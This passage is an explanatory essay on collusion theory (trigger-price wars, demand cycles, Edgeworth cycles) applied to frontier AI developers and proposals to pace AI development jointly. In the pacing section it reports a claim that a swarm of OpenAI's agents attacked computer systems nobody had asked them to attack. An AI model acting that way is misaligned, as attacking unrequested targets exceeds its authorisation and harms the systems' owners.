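# Unstable oligopolies and cycles between competition and cartel behaviour in frontier AI markets

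## What an unstable oligopoly is, and what AI developers could coordinate on

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. For example, if only two airlines fly a route, each sets its fares knowing that the other will respond. In economic theory, a few sellers may compete as hard as many sellers would, or they may learn to avoid undercutting one another and charge close to a monopolist's price. In an unstable oligopoly, the sellers move back and forth between these two states.

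So few companies build the most capable AI models that it is reasonable to ask whether these frontier developers form an unstable oligopoly. As of December 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), also known as xAI. Meta is usually named fifth. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it attended a White House meeting on frontier AI safety in September 2026 with those four and the chip maker Nvidia. Chinese companies also build strong models, many of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In any understanding among the American companies, the Chinese companies would be the competitive fringe, the sellers who take no part in the restraint and limit what it can achieve.

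### When rivals can hold back

A cartel is a group of rivals that has agreed to limit competition. In tacit collusion, rivals limit competition without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that tacit collusion need not involve any communication. They explain that it is called collusion because its outcome resembles a cartel's, so the term is a little misleading.

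The line between tacit and explicit collusion is not always clear in practice. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, separate the problem of starting an arrangement from the problem of running it. If rivals talk once to settle the terms and never again, economists call the conduct explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it a tacit agreement. The difference between starting and running an arrangement matters here because the standard theory explains how firms keep one going, but explains very little about how rivals who have never spoken come to expect the same thing of one another.

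If two firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost and set their prices only once, both end up charging what the product costs them, because at any higher price either firm could go a cent lower and take every customer. If the same firms compete repeatedly, undercutting becomes a form of defection, which means breaking a shared restraint for a short-term gain. Defection triggers a punishment phase, a period of full competition in which the defector loses the profit it would otherwise have kept earning.

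Whether that prospect deters a firm depends on how much the firm values later profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of $1 of profit earned next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. With an interest rate of R per period, it equals 1/(1 + R), so a rate of 10% gives a discount factor of about 0.91.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the basic condition as follows. There are n equal firms, and π is the profit that a monopolist would earn in one period. If every firm keeps to the monopoly price, each earns π/n in every period, a stream worth

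π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) / (1 − δ).

A firm that shaves its price captures the whole market and earns almost all of π, once. The others then price at cost for good, and the defector earns nothing more. Sharing is at least as good as undercutting if

(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Collusion is harder to sustain when there are more firms, because a firm with a small share has more customers to take from its rivals and less to lose when the arrangement breaks down. The size of the market does not affect whether collusion can be sustained.

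Steady growth in demand makes the condition easier to meet, because it raises future profits relative to what a firm could gain by cheating now. If demand grows at rate g per period, firms behave as though their discount factor were (1 + g)δ, and the threshold for δ falls to (1 − 1/n)/(1 + g).

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Equivalent ceiling on the interest rate per period | Lowest discount factor if the market grows 25% per period |
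|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.64 |

These thresholds look easy to meet. A "period" in the model is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond, which may be a few days when prices are published, and no healthy company faces an interest rate of 25% every few days. If the condition were sufficient in practice, nearly every oligopoly with public prices would quietly act as a monopoly. Many do not, so it is more important to examine the assumptions behind the formula than the formula itself.

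One assumption is that no new firms enter the market. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that growth attracts entrants. A firm that expects entrants to erode its profits anyway has less to fear from punishment. In their two-firm example, an outsider may enter in any period and push the price down to cost. If the chance of entry is one half, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Innovation also makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that an outsider with a much better product wipes out the incumbents. The incumbents then discount the future by (1 − ρ)δ, and the threshold for n firms rises to (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ρ). When ρ reaches 1/n, the threshold is 1 and no amount of patience can sustain collusion. For five firms, this happens at a 20% chance of displacement per period. Market growth of 25% per period would bring the threshold back to 0.8, so collusion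 may or may not be sustainable in a market that both grows and innovates fast.

The formula also assumes equal firms. A developer with a clearly better model gains more from a price cut than its rivals would, and their retaliation hurts it less. Restraint among unequal firms therefore usually requires giving the strongest one a larger market share, which is hard to arrange unless the firms talk to each other.

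Even where the condition holds, it shows only that restraint is possible. Competing fully in every period is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by changing course alone. The experience of competition authorities suggests that tacit restraint among more than two firms is uncommon. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) infers the European Commission's beliefs from its merger decisions, and finds that the Commission treats tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of similar size. Prosecuted cartels, by contrast, have six members on average, often of very different sizes, according to Davies and Olczak. One plausible reading is that groups of four to six firms can restrain competition but generally have to communicate to do so. However, merger decisions only record what officials believe, and larger cartels may be overrepresented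 among prosecuted ones because they may be caught more often.

### Three patterns that look alike on a price chart

Prices that collapse and later recover can come from three different processes, and people use the word "instability" for all of them.

Sometimes a price war is part of lasting collusion. Firms often work under imperfect monitoring, which means they cannot see directly whether a rival has cheated. If a firm suddenly loses sales, a rival may have cheated or demand may have fallen. In a simple model that Ivaldi and colleagues present, firms charge the monopoly price until one of them fails to sell, then wage a price war for a fixed number of periods, then return to the monopoly price. They must cut prices even if nobody cheated, because otherwise any firm could secretly undercut the others and blame weak demand for their lost sales. Low prices during such a price war do not mean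 that collusion has ended.

Prices can also cycle when sellers have no arrangement to restrain competition. In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut one another in small steps until further cuts are hardly worth making. One seller then jumps back to a high price, the others follow, and the undercutting starts again. Each seller is responding to the prices it currently faces.

In other cases the restraint does end, and a new one later replaces it. Ivaldi and colleagues, discussing firms that refuse to go along with the rest, mention that a newcomer may upset a settled understanding until the enlarged group reaches another. Collusion can also be easier to resume than to start, since, as Green and colleagues note, an industry with a history of it may not need any communication to resume after a break. An arrangement that began as an ordinary cartel could therefore return as a tacit one.

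Price data alone are often not enough to tell these processes apart, but they give hints. In Edgeworth cycles, prices fall slowly and rise suddenly. A price war within a lasting arrangement tends to follow an unexpected drop in sales and end with the same firms returning to the same terms. The collapse and re-forming of a cartel more often coincides with a change in which firms are in the market or what the law permits. The remedies also differ, because a ban on meetings between rivals can hinder the rebuilding of a cartel but will not stop a cycle that does not depend on meetings.

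### Prices, computing capacity and pace

Frontier developers could coordinate on price, as ordinary cartels do, by keeping monthly subscription fees and the usage charges that businesses pay high. They would gain at their customers' expense, and it is hard to see any benefit to the public. Sellers outside the arrangement would also gain, because they could undercut the raised price and grow, which limits how far the developers could raise it.

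AI developers could also coordinate on building less computing capacity. When firms run close to full capacity, fewer data centres mean less supply and higher prices. Ivaldi and colleagues consider this kind of restraint similar to holding back output, but with extra complications. Firms add capacity in large, infrequent steps that are hard to undo, so if one firm breaks ranks and builds first, its rivals have to adapt. Fast growth reduces this problem because all firms keep building, and rivals can pre-empt the defector in the next round. Restraint on capacity hurts both customers and chip suppliers. The suppliers' interest is visible in the debate over slowing AI development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that Nvidia's chief executive said "Run as fast as you can" when arguing against a slowdown.

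Pacing, or restraint on pace, means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. Developers might delay training stronger models or hold finished ones back for longer testing. This would save them money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a contest to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Freezing relative positions would also suit the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei proposed the 2026 slowdown, is currently winning the race. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, writes that the American giants would love to stop battling one another and be protected from China.

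The losers would include customers, who would get better models later. In September 2026, four paying subscribers argued in a federal lawsuit that an agreement to progress more slowly than under competition reduces the value of what they pay for, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Patients may also lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to make cures for most major diseases possible within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would mean that more people die before those cures arrive.

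Unlike an agreement on price, an agreement to slow the pace of development may also benefit the public. A developer that releases a dangerous system keeps the revenue but bears only part of the harm, much of which falls on people who never bought anything from it. If it slows down alone, it loses customers, and its rivals still pose most of the danger. Competition can therefore make developers move faster than they would if they could decide together. Amodei argues that this is no longer hypothetical, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two to get models to behave as intended, before they reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

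He adds that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sceptic could read that phrase as a cartel's motive, and a more sympathetic reader as the condition any company would need before it could slow down. Both may be right, since a restraint can protect profits and the public at once. The motive matters less than what the developers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a full pause but wants legislation to include speed limits. Legal limits with real penalties would weaken the temptation to defect and partly take the decision about speed away from the developers.

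The two kinds of restraint can also reinforce each other. Slower progress lowers the chance that a newcomer or a rival takes over the market (ρ in the earlier formula), which makes restraint on price easier to sustain, even if nobody slowed down for that reason.

Economists have generally doubted that firms can collude on research. Ivaldi and colleagues call it "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily see one another's projects, results are uncertain and the lags are long. Long lags make the basic condition for collusion harder to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor is 0.99 if rivals discover and answer a breach within a month. If they need three years, it is about 0.75, which is too low for five firms to sustain collusion, and by then the defector may have won outright. The first step in Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each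 developer, and he considers these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Their purpose is safety, but if their findings reached the other developers, they would also provide the monitoring whose absence has made collusion on research so implausible.

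## Theory: why price wars can be part of collusion

The basic condition for collusion, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, assumes that firms can see whether their rivals are still colluding, but often they cannot. In an MIT lecture, Ellison (2022) says this imperfect monitoring is probably the most important reason collusion is harder than the formula implies.

### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion as a problem of policing. He assumed that the firms in an industry would like to act together as a monopolist, and argued that secret price cutting stops them. A seller that quietly offers a discount wins customers at a price still well above cost until the others find out and match the offer. How well collusion works therefore depends on how quickly and reliably firms detect discounts. If detection is poor, the group has to keep its price close to the competitive level,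 so that no firm gains much by undercutting it.

Discounts are harder to hide when many customers receive them. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any single discount, the chance that they hear about at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 customers and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Stigler inferred that colluding sellers will keep to the agreed price with small buyers even while secretly undercutting it for a few large ones. By this reasoning, AI developers could easily police monthly subscription fees, which they publish, but would struggle to police a discount that one of them negotiated privately with a large bank. Governments are an exception among large buyers, because when officials open sealed bids in public, every losing bidder learns who bid lower and by how much.

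Firms that cannot see their rivals' prices have to infer secret price cuts from their own lost sales, but customers also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose about 30% of rounds but loses 40% may only be unlucky after 50 rounds, but should conclude that the die is unfair after 1,000.

Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals had good statistical grounds for suspicion. With ten sellers, 100 customers and a 90% chance that a customer stays with its usual seller, the cheat could gain extra sales from each rival equal to about 5% of the cheat's own average sales, or about 50% from all nine. If the nine rivals pooled their figures, that total fell to about 29%. Sharing information makes cheating less attractive, though one of the firms in the pool may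 be the cheat.

He also extended the argument beyond prices. He suggested that rivals should find it easiest to collude where one policy is clearly best for all of them, such as lobbying for favourable legislation. He put "directions of research" at the other extreme, where there are many possible policies and no obvious one to settle on. AI developers who wanted to slow down together would face this difficulty before any problem of cheating, since they would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down.

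### The trigger price

Stigler explained why firms cheat and how they might get caught, but he said less about what firms should do when the evidence is ambiguous. Green and Porter worked this out in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce in every period. The market price depends on total output and on a random disturbance to demand. A firm sees the price but not its rivals' output or the disturbance, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from rivals producing more.

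The firms start by holding output down, which keeps the price high. They continue as long as the price stays above an agreed level, the trigger price. If the price drops below that level, every firm switches to the output it would choose in ordinary competition and stays there for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price. Then they all hold output down again.

To see why a firm would follow this rule, let g be its expected profit in a period of restraint and w its expected profit in a period of war. F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a period of restraint, and T is the number of periods that a war lasts. During restraint, the firm's present and future profits are worth

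V = w / (1 − δ) + (g − w) / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^(T+1))F).

The term before the plus sign is the firm's value if the industry competed forever, and the rest is what collusion adds. A firm that secretly produces a little more than its share raises its own g, but it also pushes the likely price down, which raises F and brings the next price war closer. The firms have to set the trigger price and the length of the war so that these two effects cancel out and no firm gains by changing its output.

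In equilibrium, no firm cheats. Each firm can work out that cheating is unprofitable for the others, so when the price falls below the level that triggers a price war, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They start the price war anyway, because firms would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

Price wars are expensive, so colluding firms try to limit them. Green and Porter cite a result from Porter's related work that colluding firms restrict output somewhat less than a monopolist would, even between wars. This costs them some profit in each period, but it weakens the temptation to cheat, so shorter or rarer wars are enough to deter cheating.

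Before this model, economists usually read a sudden price collapse followed by a recovery as a cartel breaking down and re-forming, or as established firms trying to scare off a newcomer. Some concluded that competition authorities could leave such industries alone, because collusion was failing without intervention. Green and Porter showed that the same pattern could come from collusion that works well. In their example, an industry's trade association sends out price figures every week. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week of restraint, and each war lasts ten weeks, restraint lasts 40 weeks on average. This means about one war a year, with customers facing the collusive terms about four-fifths of the time. Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s were close to these figures.

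The model suits only some industries. The set of firms and their technology must be stable. Firms must choose only their output, so they cannot single out one suspect for punishment. They must all see the same noisy signal and know one another's costs. Frontier AI does not meet at least the stability condition, and its products are far from identical. Green and Porter call their own assumptions "quite restrictive". They also think it natural to suppose the firms made an explicit agreement, because every firm has to know the trigger price and the length of the price war.

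### A worked example with two firms

The French economist Jean Tirole devised a simpler version that needs only a few lines of algebra. In it, a price war starts whenever a firm fails to sell. Both Ellison and Nilssen, in *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides, go through it.

Two firms have the same unit cost and set prices. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, or divide equally if the prices match. In each period, nobody wants to buy with probability α. Otherwise demand is normal and the industry can earn the monopoly profit π. Each firm sees only its own sales. Ellison gives the example of two companies that supply computers to one large business, which places no order in some months. A supplier that gets no order in a given month cannot tell whether the business bought nothing or the rival won the order with a secret discount. Asking the rival would not help,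 because a rival that had cheated would also say it had sold nothing.

The firms therefore cannot charge the monopoly price in every period, however patient they are. They charge it until at least one of them sells nothing, then price at cost for T periods before returning to the monopoly price.

Let V be a firm's value during restraint and W its value at the start of a war. Nobody earns anything during the war, so

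W = δ^T × V.

During restraint, the firm earns π/2 with probability 1 − α and restraint continues. With probability α it earns nothing and a war begins. Hence

V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδW,

and combining the two equations gives

V = (1 − α)(π/2) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)).

A firm that undercuts earns all of π if there are any buyers. Its rival then sells nothing, so a war begins whether or not there was demand. Restraint is at least as good if

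V ≥ (1 − α)π + δW.

Replacing V on the left with the expression for it above, and simplifying, turns this into δ(V − W) ≥ π/2. The left side is the cost of starting a war, discounted by one period. The right side is the extra half of the market that the cheat captures. Substituting the values of V and W gives the condition in its final form:

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

Suppose the monopoly profit is $100, the discount factor is 0.9 and there is a 10% chance of no demand. Cheating gains a firm $50. If wars last one period, a firm's expected value is about $413 while colluding (V) and $372 at the start of a war (W). Starting a war then costs the firm 0.9 × $41, or roughly $37, which is too little to deter cheating. If wars last two periods, V is about $384 and W about $311, so starting a war costs about $66 and the firms keep to the monopoly price. Each further period of war would lower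 V, so the firms do best with the shortest war that deters cheating, as Nilssen shows.

More noise means longer wars. With the discount factor held at 0.9, the condition gives the following results.

| Chance of no demand (α) | Shortest war that deters cheating, in periods | Share of periods spent at war | Value of collusion, compared with charging the monopoly price in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
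| 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.40 | 8 | 76% | 33% |
| 0.44 | 25 | 92% | 21% |
| Above 0.444 | No war is long enough | – | – |

The cut-off comes from letting T grow without limit. The term with δ^(T+1) then disappears, leaving the condition 2(1 − α)δ ≥ 1, which fails at a discount factor of 0.9 once α exceeds 4/9. If demand vanishes half the time or more, firms cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are.

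Collusion achieves little near the cut-off. At α = 0.4, the firms price at cost in about three periods out of four. If they could tell an absence of buyers from a secret discount, their arrangement would be worth three times as much, because they would not have to start a price war when neither had cheated. This is why an auditor or trade body that reports each firm's sales can be so useful to a cartel.

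Price wars of fixed length are easy to analyse, but colluding firms can do better. Ellison describes later work by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which the firms end a war only when the market price has dropped far enough. Each firm then has a reason to push the price down, because a low price ends the war sooner. In the best scheme, the firms also punish only on the clearest evidence of cheating. Pearce (1992), quoted in a blog post titled *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that firms generally do worse with a milder punishment for a wider range of outcomes, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

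### Why not call off the war?

Firms start the price war even though they are confident that nobody cheated, and they would all earn more by ignoring the low price that triggered it and continuing to collude. They could renegotiate to avoid the war, but if they expect to do so, the threat of war is empty and cheating becomes profitable.

Green and Porter raise this question, as does Ellison, and both papers answer that firms have to fight when the evidence looks suspicious, because otherwise no firm would have had an interest in restraint to begin with. This explains why the firms need price wars, but not why they would go through with one when the time comes. The objection has real force on that point, because the equilibrium only rules out a change of course by one firm acting alone, and the firms could still change course together.

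One reply is that acting together may be difficult. While its rivals price at cost, a firm that raises its price sells nothing, so no firm can end the war by itself. The firms would have to raise prices at the same time, which usually requires talking, and talking is risky where price fixing is illegal. Tacit colluders might therefore be stuck with wars that an explicit cartel could cancel at a meeting. If so, a ban on meetings could help tacit collusion by making the threat of war more believable. But the firms also need to communicate to settle on a trigger price, and if they managed to agree on one, they could probably agree to waive it.

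Firms can also punish a suspected cheater without hurting everyone. Ellison describes a proposal by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin for markets in which the evidence points to a particular firm. Suppose one firm sells mostly in the east and the other mostly in the west. If prices sag in the east, the eastern firm probably cheated. The firms can then shift some of the eastern firm's market share to the western firm for a while and keep prices high throughout. The western firm profits from the punishment, so it has no reason to forgive its rival. This answers the objection, but it also removes the price war, so an outsider would see steady prices and changing market shares. AI models differ from one another more than wheat or steel does, so the evidence in AI markets might point to a particular firm more often.

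Ellison mentions Harrington's argument that a sudden price collapse may lead investigators to look for a cartel. A firm that wants to avoid attention will be less likely to cheat if cheating could set off a price war. But the same worry should make its rivals reluctant to start a war over a single bad month.

The dispute is hard to settle by looking at real cartels. In many of them, a member is known to have cheated and a price war followed. Ellison points out that price wars without cheating are much harder to establish, because the theory assumes that cheating is invisible.

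### Booms, slumps and what firms expect next

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that colluding firms would sometimes lower their prices even if none could cheat in secret. In their model, demand goes up and down at random. Every firm sees the state of demand before it sets its price, and sees its rivals' prices afterwards. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom gains more than usual because the market is larger. The punishment is the loss of future collusive profits, and since booms arrive at random, the size of this loss does not depend on whether there is a boom today. In a big enough boom, the gain from undercutting therefore exceeds the loss.

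The firms respond by cutting the price themselves, just far enough that undercutting no longer pays. Nilssen works through a case with two firms and two equally likely states of demand. If π₁ is the industry's monopoly profit in a slump and π₂ its monopoly profit in a boom, the firms can charge the monopoly price in both states only if

δ ≥ 2 / (3 + π₁/π₂).

The threshold discount factor is 0.50 when monopoly profit is the same in booms and slumps, and it rises to 0.57 if a boom doubles that profit from $100 to $200. At a discount factor of 0.55, the firms can still collect the full $100 in slumps, but only δπ₁/(2 − 3δ), or about $157, in booms. Suppose demand falls in a straight line to zero at a price of $100, production costs nothing and a boom doubles sales at every price. The monopoly price is then $50 in both states, but the colluding firms charge $50 in a slump and only about $27 in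 a boom.

The discount factor has to be quite low for this to happen. With five firms, the same swing in demand raises the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.84, and firms with a discount factor above 0.84 don't need to lower their price. "Price war" is also a misleading name for the result, because the firms lower their price to keep the collusion going, not to fight or punish each other. In an earlier version of the article, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) note that if the firms could choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one, they would actually switch to competitive pricing in booms and collude the rest of the time.

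A good year for the economy usually affects the next one, so assuming that demand is random from one period to the next is convenient but unrealistic. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) let demand rise and fall in a cycle that firms can foresee, and conclude that collusion is harder to sustain when demand is falling.

Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains the result by comparing two moments with equal demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. A firm that cheats gains the same amount at either moment, but it puts larger profits at risk when demand is rising, because the best periods are about to come.

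Suppose, for example, that two firms have a discount factor of 0.6 and that monopoly profit follows a repeating cycle of $100, $150, $200 and $150. When profit is $150, a firm gains $75 by cheating. It gives up future profits worth about $124 if demand is rising, but only about $101 if demand is falling. Collusion is most fragile at the peak, where cheating gains $100 and costs about $106, because the immediate gain is largest and firms know that profits are about to fall.

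In both theories, collusion is weakest when profits today are large compared with the profits that firms expect later. Rotemberg and Saloner find collusion hardest in booms and Haltiwanger and Harrington find it hardest in recessions, but this difference comes largely from how they use those words. As Fabra points out, when demand is random, an unusually good period is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. A boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's sense is therefore also a time when firms expect demand to fall, as they do in Haltiwanger and Harrington's recessions.

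Limits on capacity can reverse the prediction about recessions. To punish a cheat, its rivals have to flood the market, which they cannot do if they are already selling all they can make. Fabra shows that when capacity is tight enough, collusion is harder to sustain while demand is growing, because the threat of punishment is weak. In a slump, rivals have spare capacity, so the threat is stronger. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose how much capacity to build and find that when capacity is expensive, prices are generally lower in the upswing than in the downswing at the same level of demand, the opposite of Haltiwanger and Harrington's pattern.

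These results have mixed implications for AI developers. Developers should find it easier to refrain from cutting prices while they all expect the market to keep growing, and this restraint would be most likely to break down when they began to expect spending on AI to level off or fall. But computing capacity is expensive, and if developers have little to spare, none of them could take on many of a rival's customers at short notice. That weakens both the temptation to undercut rivals and the threat of retaliation that is supposed to deter it.

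### When a rival may not survive

All of these models assume that the same firms stay in the market forever. Fershtman and Pakes (1999), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, drop that assumption. Their firms differ in strength, invest in better products, and enter and leave the market. The firms also know one another's situation, so neither secret discounts nor misread signals can cause price wars in this model.

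Fershtman and Pakes find that collusion is hard to sustain when a firm in the market is likely to leave soon. The risk of closing weakens the threat of punishment just as the risk of displacement by an outsider does. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% chance of closing before the next period, a firm behaves as though its discount factor were 0.45, which is below the threshold for collusion even between two firms. If low prices will hasten the weak firm's exit, a stronger rival may also have a reason to start a price war, partly as an investment in having one fewer competitor. Rivals might tolerate a healthy competitor for years, then cut prices once it begins to run short of money.

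Fershtman and Pakes compared an industry that could collude with one that could not, and only the colluding industry had price wars. This makes sense if a price war means a fall from a price that collusion had raised, because an industry that always competes never has such a price.

They also found that customers did better under collusion. Prices were often higher, but having more and better products outweighed this on balance. The result comes from a numerical analysis of a model, so it shows that such an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The benefit to customers in the model also depends on firms investing in better products, so an agreement to hold back product development would undermine it.

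### Telling the theories apart in data

All the models allow for periods of low prices, but they differ in when those periods should occur and what else should be observable at the time.

| Model | What leads to low prices | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | Firms cannot easily detect secret discounts | Prices close to the competitive level where monitoring is poor, and bigger discounts for large buyers than for small ones |
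| Green and Porter | A low price or a loss of sales that firms cannot explain | Sudden drops after unexpectedly weak demand, then a return to the old price by the same firms |
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Strong demand that every firm can see | Prices that fall relative to the monopoly price in booms, without any firm having cheated |
| Haltiwanger and Harrington | An expected fall in demand | At the same level of demand, lower prices when demand is falling than when it is rising |
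| Fershtman and Pakes | A firm that may soon leave the market | Wars that cluster around changes in which firms are present and how strong they are |

Testing these predictions requires knowing what the firms knew. In Green and Porter's model, a drop in sales that no firm could explain could set off a price war, but a drop they had all expected would not. Sales figures alone don't show whether the firms expected a drop, so a researcher also needs forecasts, trade reports or internal documents from the time.

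Comparisons across industries only partly support any of the theories. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, examined the largest price falls in concentrated industries and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. In industries with high profit margins, prices tended to move against the business cycle, which is closer to what Rotemberg and Saloner predict. But industry-wide averages could easily hide a ten-week price war, so the lack of visible wars in such data is weak evidence against Green and Porter.

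Steady prices are the hardest to interpret. If firms can see everything their rivals do, the threat of punishment deters cheating so well that they never have to carry it out. Green and Porter regard this as a practical weakness of the older theories, because a researcher may then be unable to tell from the price record whether the firms were colluding or competing.

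## Theory: why prices can cycle without any agreement

Prices can rise and fall repeatedly even among sellers who have never cooperated to keep them high. The theories of price wars, by contrast, start from firms that do cooperate and explain why that cooperation sometimes breaks down.

### Too little capacity for a stable price

Francis Edgeworth, an Oxford economist, argued in an essay on monopoly, first published in Italian in 1897, that two rival sellers might never settle on a price. Antoine Augustin Cournot had concluded in 1838 that they would settle on one between the monopoly and competitive levels. *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) explains that Edgeworth's result depends on limited supply. Edgeworth imagined two owners of mineral springs who together could not supply everyone who would want the water if it were free. An owner who charged more than the other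 would therefore keep some customers, and the price would "vibrate irregularly for an indefinite length of time".

Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to $10 for it. Two sellers have no costs and can serve 60 buyers each. If both charge $10, each sells 50 units and earns $500. A seller that cuts its price to $9.99 sells 60 units and earns $599.40, which leaves its rival with 40 buyers and $400. The rival then does better by cutting to $9.98, and the undercutting continues.

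The undercutting stops near $6.67. A seller that cut its price to $6.66 would earn 60 × $6.66 = $399.60. If it instead raised its price to $10, it would earn $400 from the 40 buyers its cheaper rival can't serve. So it raises its price to $10, the rival raises its price to $9.99, and the undercutting starts again.

Whatever prices the two sellers charge, at least one of them can gain by changing its price. If they charge the same price, either can gain by cutting its price slightly or, once the price is low enough, by raising it to $10. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller can raise its price part of the way towards the other's and still sell all 60 units.

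Edgeworth's sellers are short-sighted, because each expects its rival's current price to last and is always wrong. If they instead anticipate each other, as in modern game theory, they choose their prices at random so that neither can reliably undercut the other. *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) gives the general formula. In the example, each seller picks a price between $6.67 and $10, and the chance that it picks p or less is 3 − 20/p. It charges less than $8 half the time. A lower price wins more buyers but earns less from each. With these odds the two effects cancel, so a seller expects to earn $400 at any price in that range.

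Buyers then pay $8.00 on average, compared with an average price of about $8.33 over a complete Edgeworth cycle. The gap widens as the sellers gain capacity.

| Units each seller can supply | Lowest price in the cycle | Average price paid if sellers randomise | Average price over a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 60 | $6.67 | $8.00 | $8.33 |
| 70 | $4.29 | $6.00 | $7.14 |
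| 80 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $6.25 |
| 90 | $1.11 | $2.00 | $5.56 |
| 100 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |

If each seller can supply 50 units, they don't compete for buyers and the price stays at $10. If each can supply 100, either could serve the whole market, and standard theory predicts that the price will equal cost. Fonseca and Normann think prices could still cycle in that case, because sellers making no profit have nothing to lose by starting a new cycle.

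In general, prices are unstable in this way when the sellers together can serve more than the whole market, but the rest could not serve all of it if any one seller dropped out. If the sellers are equal in size, this requires total capacity between 100% and 200% of demand with two sellers, and between 100% and 125% with five.

Within that range, collusion is also easy to sustain. Fonseca and Normann calculate that the lowest discount factor that sustains it is 1/n for n firms, which is 0.20 for five firms, while the basic formula with unlimited capacity gives 0.80. A firm already selling most of what it can make has little to gain from undercutting. Price cycles in such a market would suggest that the firms had failed to coordinate, even though they could have sustained an arrangement once they had one.

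### Where the capacity comes from

The sellers in the example start with a given capacity, but real firms decide how much to build. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman model two firms that build capacity first and then set prices. Suppose the market price is $10 minus $1 for each unit sold, and each unit of capacity costs $1 to build and nothing to use. Each firm then builds 3 units, and both charge $4, the stable price that Cournot's theory predicts. If they could instead set prices first and then produce to order, competition would drive the price down to $1.

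The price is stable only because neither firm has overbuilt. If each had 4 units, they would have to charge $2 to sell everything, and each would take in $8. A firm that raised its price to $3 would still sell 3 units to customers its rival couldn't supply and take in $9, so the $2 price would not last. In this example, prices become unstable once each firm has more than about 3.3 units, only 11% more than it would have chosen to build. A modest error in forecasting demand could lead firms to overbuild by that much.

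Kreps and Scheinkman argue that the outcome depends on the order in which firms make decisions and on what they know at the time. They say they did not mean to portray any important industry.

### Cycles among firms that look ahead

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) shows that prices can cycle even when firms plan ahead and have no capacity limits. In its model, two firms take turns setting prices. Each price is fixed for two periods, and the rival responds halfway through. A firm bases its response only on its rival's current price, but takes all the later consequences into account. Economists have since looked for such cycles in petrol prices, and pricing software can learn to produce them.

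One of their examples amounts to a market where prices are whole dollars from $0 to $6, buyers want 6 − p units at price p, and production is free. The monopoly price is $3, which earns $9 per period.

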